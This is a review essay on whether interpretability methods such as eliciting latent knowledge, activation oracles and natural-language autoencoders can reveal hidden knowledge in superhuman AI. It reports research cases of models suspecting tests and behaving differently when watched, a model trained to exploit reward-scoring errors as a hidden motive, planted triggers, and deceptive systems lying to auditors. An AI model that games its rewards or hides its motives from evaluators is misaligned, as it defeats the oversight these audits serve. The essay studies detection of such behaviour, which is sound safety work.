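In all three cases, researchers could check an answer without first understanding the model. AlphaZero's search showed which moves were good, and records of real choices showed which theories predicted behaviour. The researchers also had an efficient way to find where to look. Schut and colleagues looked for positions on which two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed, and Binz and colleagues looked for choices that Centaur predicted but the theory did not.

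The tiny networks are the clearest example of knowledge that came from a model's internals, because the researchers could state what they had found and test it without the network. But to get such clear results, they had to use networks small enough to plot, fitted to simple tasks. AlphaZero is much larger and surpasses human experts, but no one has defined what the grandmasters learned from it. Neither of these is a language model, and the third example, which is one, contributed only its predictions.

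## Could interpretability reveal safety-relevant knowledge held by superhuman systems?

AlphaZero's search could show that a surprising chess move worked, so the researchers always knew the right answer to their puzzles. Safety researchers hope to learn from systems in cases where people can't check the answer so easily. Suppose a superhuman system, one that outperforms the best human experts in a domain, recommends a new drug. Its developers might want to learn three different things from its internals:

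| What they want to learn | Example | How they could check it |
|---|---|---|
| A fact about the world that the system hasn't stated | The drug will damage some patients' livers | Run a trial, which could take years |
| A fact about the system itself | It gave safe advice only because it suspected a test | Look for indirect signs, since nobody can observe a suspicion |
| A concept that people lack | A property of molecules that predicts side effects and that no chemist has noticed | Teach it to chemists and see whether their predictions improve |

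Success at revealing one kind of knowledge is weak evidence that interpretability can reveal the others. For example, an auditor would need no new concept to discover that a system suspects it is being tested, because everyone knows what a test is.

### Two older proposals

In 2019, Evan Hubinger described an idea of the interpretability researcher Chris Olah's that became known as microscope AI. Developers would train a network to predict data but never let it act. Researchers would study what it had learned, and people would use that knowledge to make their own decisions. In a 2025 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI had become good at predicting DNA and protein sequences, but that people often couldn't understand the patterns behind the predictions. He thought interpretability could help people understand them.

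The chess study and the tiny networks fitted to animals' choices are close to what Olah proposed. But the proposal's safety benefit has mostly gone unused, because developers now let their most capable models write code and operate other software.

In 2021, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, posed a harder problem called eliciting latent knowledge. In its main example, an AI system guards a diamond, and a camera shows the diamond in place. The system's activations might contain the information that a thief has stuck a photograph over the lens. Researchers could train a second network, the reporter, to answer questions from those activations, using cases in which people know the truth. But a reporter could get all of these cases right either by translating what the system knows or by predicting what a person watching the camera would believe. The two methods give different answers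 only when the camera image misleads people, and people can't label those cases correctly.

Collin Burns and colleagues tried to do without labels. They looked for a direction along which a statement and its negation get opposite answers. If a probe gives the statement a probability of p and the negation a probability of q, training minimises

(p − (1 − q))² + min(p, q)²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalises a probe that answers 0.5 to everything. For p = 0.9 and q = 0.2, the sum is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. For p = q = 0.5, it is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. The method found directions that correlated with truth. But a direction that represents what most people believe could meet both conditions equally well, so the problem of the two reporters remains.

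Nobody has solved that problem. Researchers have developed several new ways to get unfamiliar information out of models, but have tested them mostly on questions whose answers they already know.

### Inventing words for a model's concepts

If people have no word for one of a model's concepts, they could invent one. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) did this with Gemma 3, a small Google model with four billion parameters. A word enters a model as a list of numbers called its embedding. The researchers added a new word and trained only its embedding. Each training example contained a question, the request "Give me a [new word] answer", and a response of the desired kind, such as a single sentence.

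They then asked the model what the word meant. To test its description, they put the description into the request in place of the new word and measured how much the responses changed:

(result with the description − normal result) ÷ (result in the training examples − normal result)

For instance, Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for the word that meant single-sentence answers. Gemma's answers normally averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training examples averaged 1.2. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average fell to 15.8, which closed 65% of the gap. The same request reduced the median for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different model, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call words like this machine-only synonyms because people wouldn't expect them to have that effect.

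For longer descriptions, Gemini summarised Gemma's answers to a dozen questions about each new word:

| Behaviour | New word | Longer description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average for seven behaviours | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The test has a weakness, because a description can change a model's behaviour without helping a person understand the concept. For wrong answers, the description changed the model's behaviour more than the new word did, but it contained requests for things like random strings of characters, which poorly explain what a wrong answer is.

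The researchers had also chosen almost all of the concepts themselves. The main exception was a word for answers to which a Gemini model assigns a higher probability than a reference answer, a property that people would struggle to define. Gemma gave such answers 67% of the time when the prompt used the new word, compared with 28% when it was given only five examples. This concept comes closest to the third kind of knowledge in the table above, but the learner was another model, and nobody tried to teach the concept to people.

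### Asking the model to teach

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose a form of interpretability in which the model teaches a person through a long conversation, working out what the person does and doesn't understand and adapting its explanations. They imagine a talking version of AlphaZero. It might find that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play, introduce a concept called "super_chess_37", and set puzzles slightly beyond what the player could solve alone.

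In the real chess study, nobody could say what two puzzles for the same concept had in common. Such a dialogue could help with this weakness by letting the player ask. But all the examples are hypothetical, so there are no results to judge. Kim and colleagues expect the method to be hard to evaluate because every conversation is different and the learner's replies are part of the method. One possible test would give some players the dialogue and others only the puzzles, then compare their performance on new puzzles.

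The proposal also depends on the model cooperating. For high-stakes uses with models that might be deceptive, Kim and colleagues recommend examining the internals directly. They suggest researchers could combine the two approaches by questioning a model while altering its activations, then checking its explanations against the observed effects.

### Turning activations into sentences

Another group of methods translates activations into ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained a language model, the oracle, to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. In one test, the other model gave hints about a secret word, "tree", without ever saying it, and the oracle identified both the word and the aim of the game. But such results can mislead because, as *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out, an oracle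 might reconstruct the text the model was reading and answer from that, without using anything the model had worked out.

Training an oracle also requires questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) avoid this requirement in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* by training two modified copies of the model together. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of a word's embedding and writes a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor reads only those paragraphs and tries to reproduce the original activation. Both are trained to minimize the squared distance between the original activation and the reconstruction.

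Nothing in that goal requires readable text. The researchers therefore started by training both copies on summaries written by Claude, and they penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from that style. They scored the results by the share of variation explained:

1 − (squared distance from the original) ÷ (squared distance between the original and the average activation)

If the original is (0.6, 0.8), the average is (0, 0) and the reconstruction is (0.6, 0.3), the squared distance from the original is 0.25 to the reconstruction and 1 to the average, so the score is 0.75. The real scores, calculated over many activations, rose from 0.3–0.4 after the summaries to 0.6–0.8 at the end of training.

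A text can score high and still omit what matters. In the example, the reconstruction gets the first number exactly right but loses most of the second, which might be the one an auditor cares about. This is a realistic worry because the J-space accounted for no more than 10% of the variation in Claude's activations but controlled much of what the model could report.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) raise the more basic objection that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. Similarly, "the house with the green door" can identify a house without saying what happens inside.

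Interventions provide some evidence against the most pessimistic reading. In one experiment, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but a line of code in its instructions rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the verbalizer's text to say that even numbers were penalised, converted both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model became much more likely to give an odd number, although the edit contained no instruction to do so. The behaviour was fragile, and the team couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service. Šekrst and Geld accept that the altered state influenced the choice, but point out that it could represent the task's instructions rather than a belief about rewards.

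The texts also contain many false statements, and further training didn't make these rarer. Claims were more reliable when they concerned the general theme of a passage rather than specific details, or when they recurred at neighbouring words. The researchers could establish this only for claims about the passage, which they could read, because they had no comparable way to check claims about the model's reasoning.

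### Suspicions, motives and unstated facts

Verbalizers have had their best results with facts about the system itself. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The verbalizer's texts mentioned Russian well before the answer began, as though the model had inferred that the user was a Russian speaker. The researchers suspected that some prompts in the training data had been translated into English while their responses were left in the original language, and they searched for such data and found it.

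Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs that the model suspected a test on 26% of problems from a popular coding benchmark, in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions, and in less than 1% of real conversations. The signs became more common when researchers pushed the activations towards a direction for being tested, and tended to become less common when they rewrote the prompts to look more realistic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that verbalizers can detect suspicions that a model doesn't state. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state representing artificial wording or a benchmark's format would respond to these changes in the same way. The comparisons show that the model distinguishes tests from ordinary use, but not that it draws any conclusion from the difference.

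In another test, an AI auditor looked for a hidden motive in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Anthropic had trained the model to exploit supposed errors in the system that scores its answers, which made it do odd things like put chocolate in recipes. Without access to the training data, the auditor identified the motive in 12–15% of attempts with a verbalizer and in less than 3% with other tools. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) extended the method to the differences between an altered model and its original. The extended method recovered most of the secret words that researchers had trained into test models, but did worse than the best existing methods at detecting models that had become broadly harmful after narrow training.

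Verbalizers are less useful for explaining ordinary behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), an AI predicted whether a particular edit to a prompt would change a model's response. It did no better when given the output of a verbalizer, or of either of two other tools, than with the conversation alone. When the edit did change the response, the verbalizer's text explicitly stated the cause only 0.6% of the time.

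Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested for facts about the world that a model had not stated. They used texts for which they knew the writer's age group, historical period or native language. They asked Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, for these facts in 32 wordings, giving it either the text or verbalizations of four to eight activations from the text. The model did better from the verbalizations for almost every wording, so it had apparently picked up information that it didn't use when it answered from the text.

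However, Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen just by reading the text, so the verbalizations had uncovered knowledge that was hidden in a weak model but easy to get from a strong one. Accuracy at identifying the historical period also fell after the first fifth of training, even as the reconstructions kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbalizer may drop information that is useful to an auditor if it contributes little to reconstructing the activation.

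### From this record to superhuman systems

Some of this evidence supports the hope that people could learn from superhuman systems. Models form structure that people can find and use, including structure that nobody explicitly trained them to form. World-class players got better at finding AlphaZero's moves, and scientists turned a pattern from a two-unit network into an equation.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, offer another reason for optimism. They trained models to base their predictions partly on a library of more than 33,000 labelled concepts. As they increased training compute over three orders of magnitude, the models' representations matched human concepts more closely. But the training encouraged this match, and the largest model had only eight billion parameters, so we can't infer from this trend what an ordinary superhuman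 system would do. The larger models also separated the labelled concepts more cleanly from everything else they had learned, and that remainder would be a natural place to look for unfamiliar concepts.

Most of the evidence suggests otherwise. The findings are mostly rediscoveries of concepts people already had. Researchers usually started with a human theory, such as global workspace theory or the grammar of displaced phrases, which made them unlikely to find an unknown concept. Even methods without labels tend to rely on human writing. When Balasubramanian and Feizi gave their agent a database with little legal text, it couldn't work out what proposed laws were about. Adding legal documents fixed this. For a concept that no person has written about, there would be no documents to add unless the system produced examples itself, as AlphaZero did by playing games.

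The strongest claims to new knowledge also come from areas with an independent check, such as chess positions and records of animals' choices. The newer methods, too, have been tested only where researchers could check the results. Researchers knew the secret word, had planted the hidden motive, and had a record of each author's native language. For Qwen, they also had a stronger model for comparison, but there may be no stronger model to compare with a superhuman system.

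A defender could answer that scientists validate every instrument on known cases before they trust it on unknown ones. This is reasonable if the unknown cases resemble the known ones, but in the diamond example they don't, because people understood every known case well enough to label it.

### Knowledge that arrives as an answer

People can also learn from a powerful system without looking inside it. *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (May 2026), describes a Google DeepMind system that had settled nine problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The system wrote its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, so people can know the proofs are correct without trusting the system or understanding its activations.

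Experts have already used an idea from a machine's output in their own work. According to a conjecture from the 1970s, the numbers in any large finite set must produce nearly as many different sums or products as possible. For example, the set {1, 2, 3} gives five sums and six products. Aaronson reports that mathematicians found a counterexample among the real numbers. They did almost all the work, but an AI system's earlier refutation of a different conjecture had directly inspired them. This is at least as good a case of experts learning from a machine as the chess study, and it required no interpretability.

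Checkable answers help much less with the other kinds of knowledge. A proof checker confirms that a theorem follows from its assumptions, whatever the aims of the system that wrote the proof. But no one can state "this system has no hidden aims" as a theorem about a large language model and expect a useful proof. A trial could eventually show whether a claim about a drug is true, but the developers wanted to know before they gave the drug to patients.

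### Are large models too complex to explain?

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that researchers will ever explain large models by tracing their internal mechanisms. They point out that a modern model's parameters take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might be a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte, so the model would have to be compressed about a billionfold. If this were possible, they argue, engineers could probably have built a far simpler model. A short explanation would also leave out rare cases, where the risks often are.

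Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude from a list of disappointing results that the returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent". A DeepMind team spent months tracing one ability in a model with 70 billion parameters, but the components it found worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. DeepMind later gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests.

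Futrell and Mahowald quote this argument as an example of a wider pessimism about whether complex behaviour can be explained. They partly blame such attitudes for an estrangement between people who build language models and people who study language and the mind. They think linguistics helps to counter the pessimism because it describes language in terms that people can understand and use, even though brains are also extremely complex.

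The argument about size is also weaker against narrow questions. The question of whether a model represents its input as a likely test, for example, has a short answer however large the model is. Hendrycks and Hiscott object mainly to explaining behaviour by starting from a model's smallest parts, not to asking such questions. They favour studying patterns across many neurons, which they have used to make models more honest.

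The discovery of the faulty training data behind the Russian answers shows that interpretability has now produced some returns. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the verbalizer as a black box that doesn't trace mechanisms, so this success fits Hendrycks and Hiscott's preference for higher-level methods. Hendrycks and Hiscott's point about rare cases is harder to answer, because sparse autoencoders recovered mainly the most common features in the experiment with artificial activations, and a dangerous tendency may appear only occasionally.

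### When a system has reason to mislead

A deceptive system may behave differently when it detects a test, and it can lie when asked directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think a verbalizer might still report honestly, since its training rewards a complete description of the activation rather than a flattering one. They also warn that some information may be impossible to put into words. For example, a model may be unable to describe a trigger that someone has planted in it, even though other methods can detect the trigger.

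The verbalizer starts as a copy of the system under investigation, so it could share the system's blind spots. The results also depend on the choice of layer. The audit of the model with a hidden motive used a layer that earlier work had identified as relevant. Descriptions from verbalizers trained on a later layer included some of the odd preferences but not the motive behind them. With a new system, nobody would know in advance which layer to use.

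An audit is therefore much more informative when it finds something. A suspicious text gives researchers a hypothesis they can test in other ways, as they did with the Russian answers. A clean result is weaker evidence. If an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance of a hidden motive, and the method detects such motives 15% of the time and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers the probability only to 0.85 ÷ 1.85, or 46%. Ten independent clean audits would lower it to 16%, but repeated audits of the same uninformative layer aren't independent and would barely lower it.
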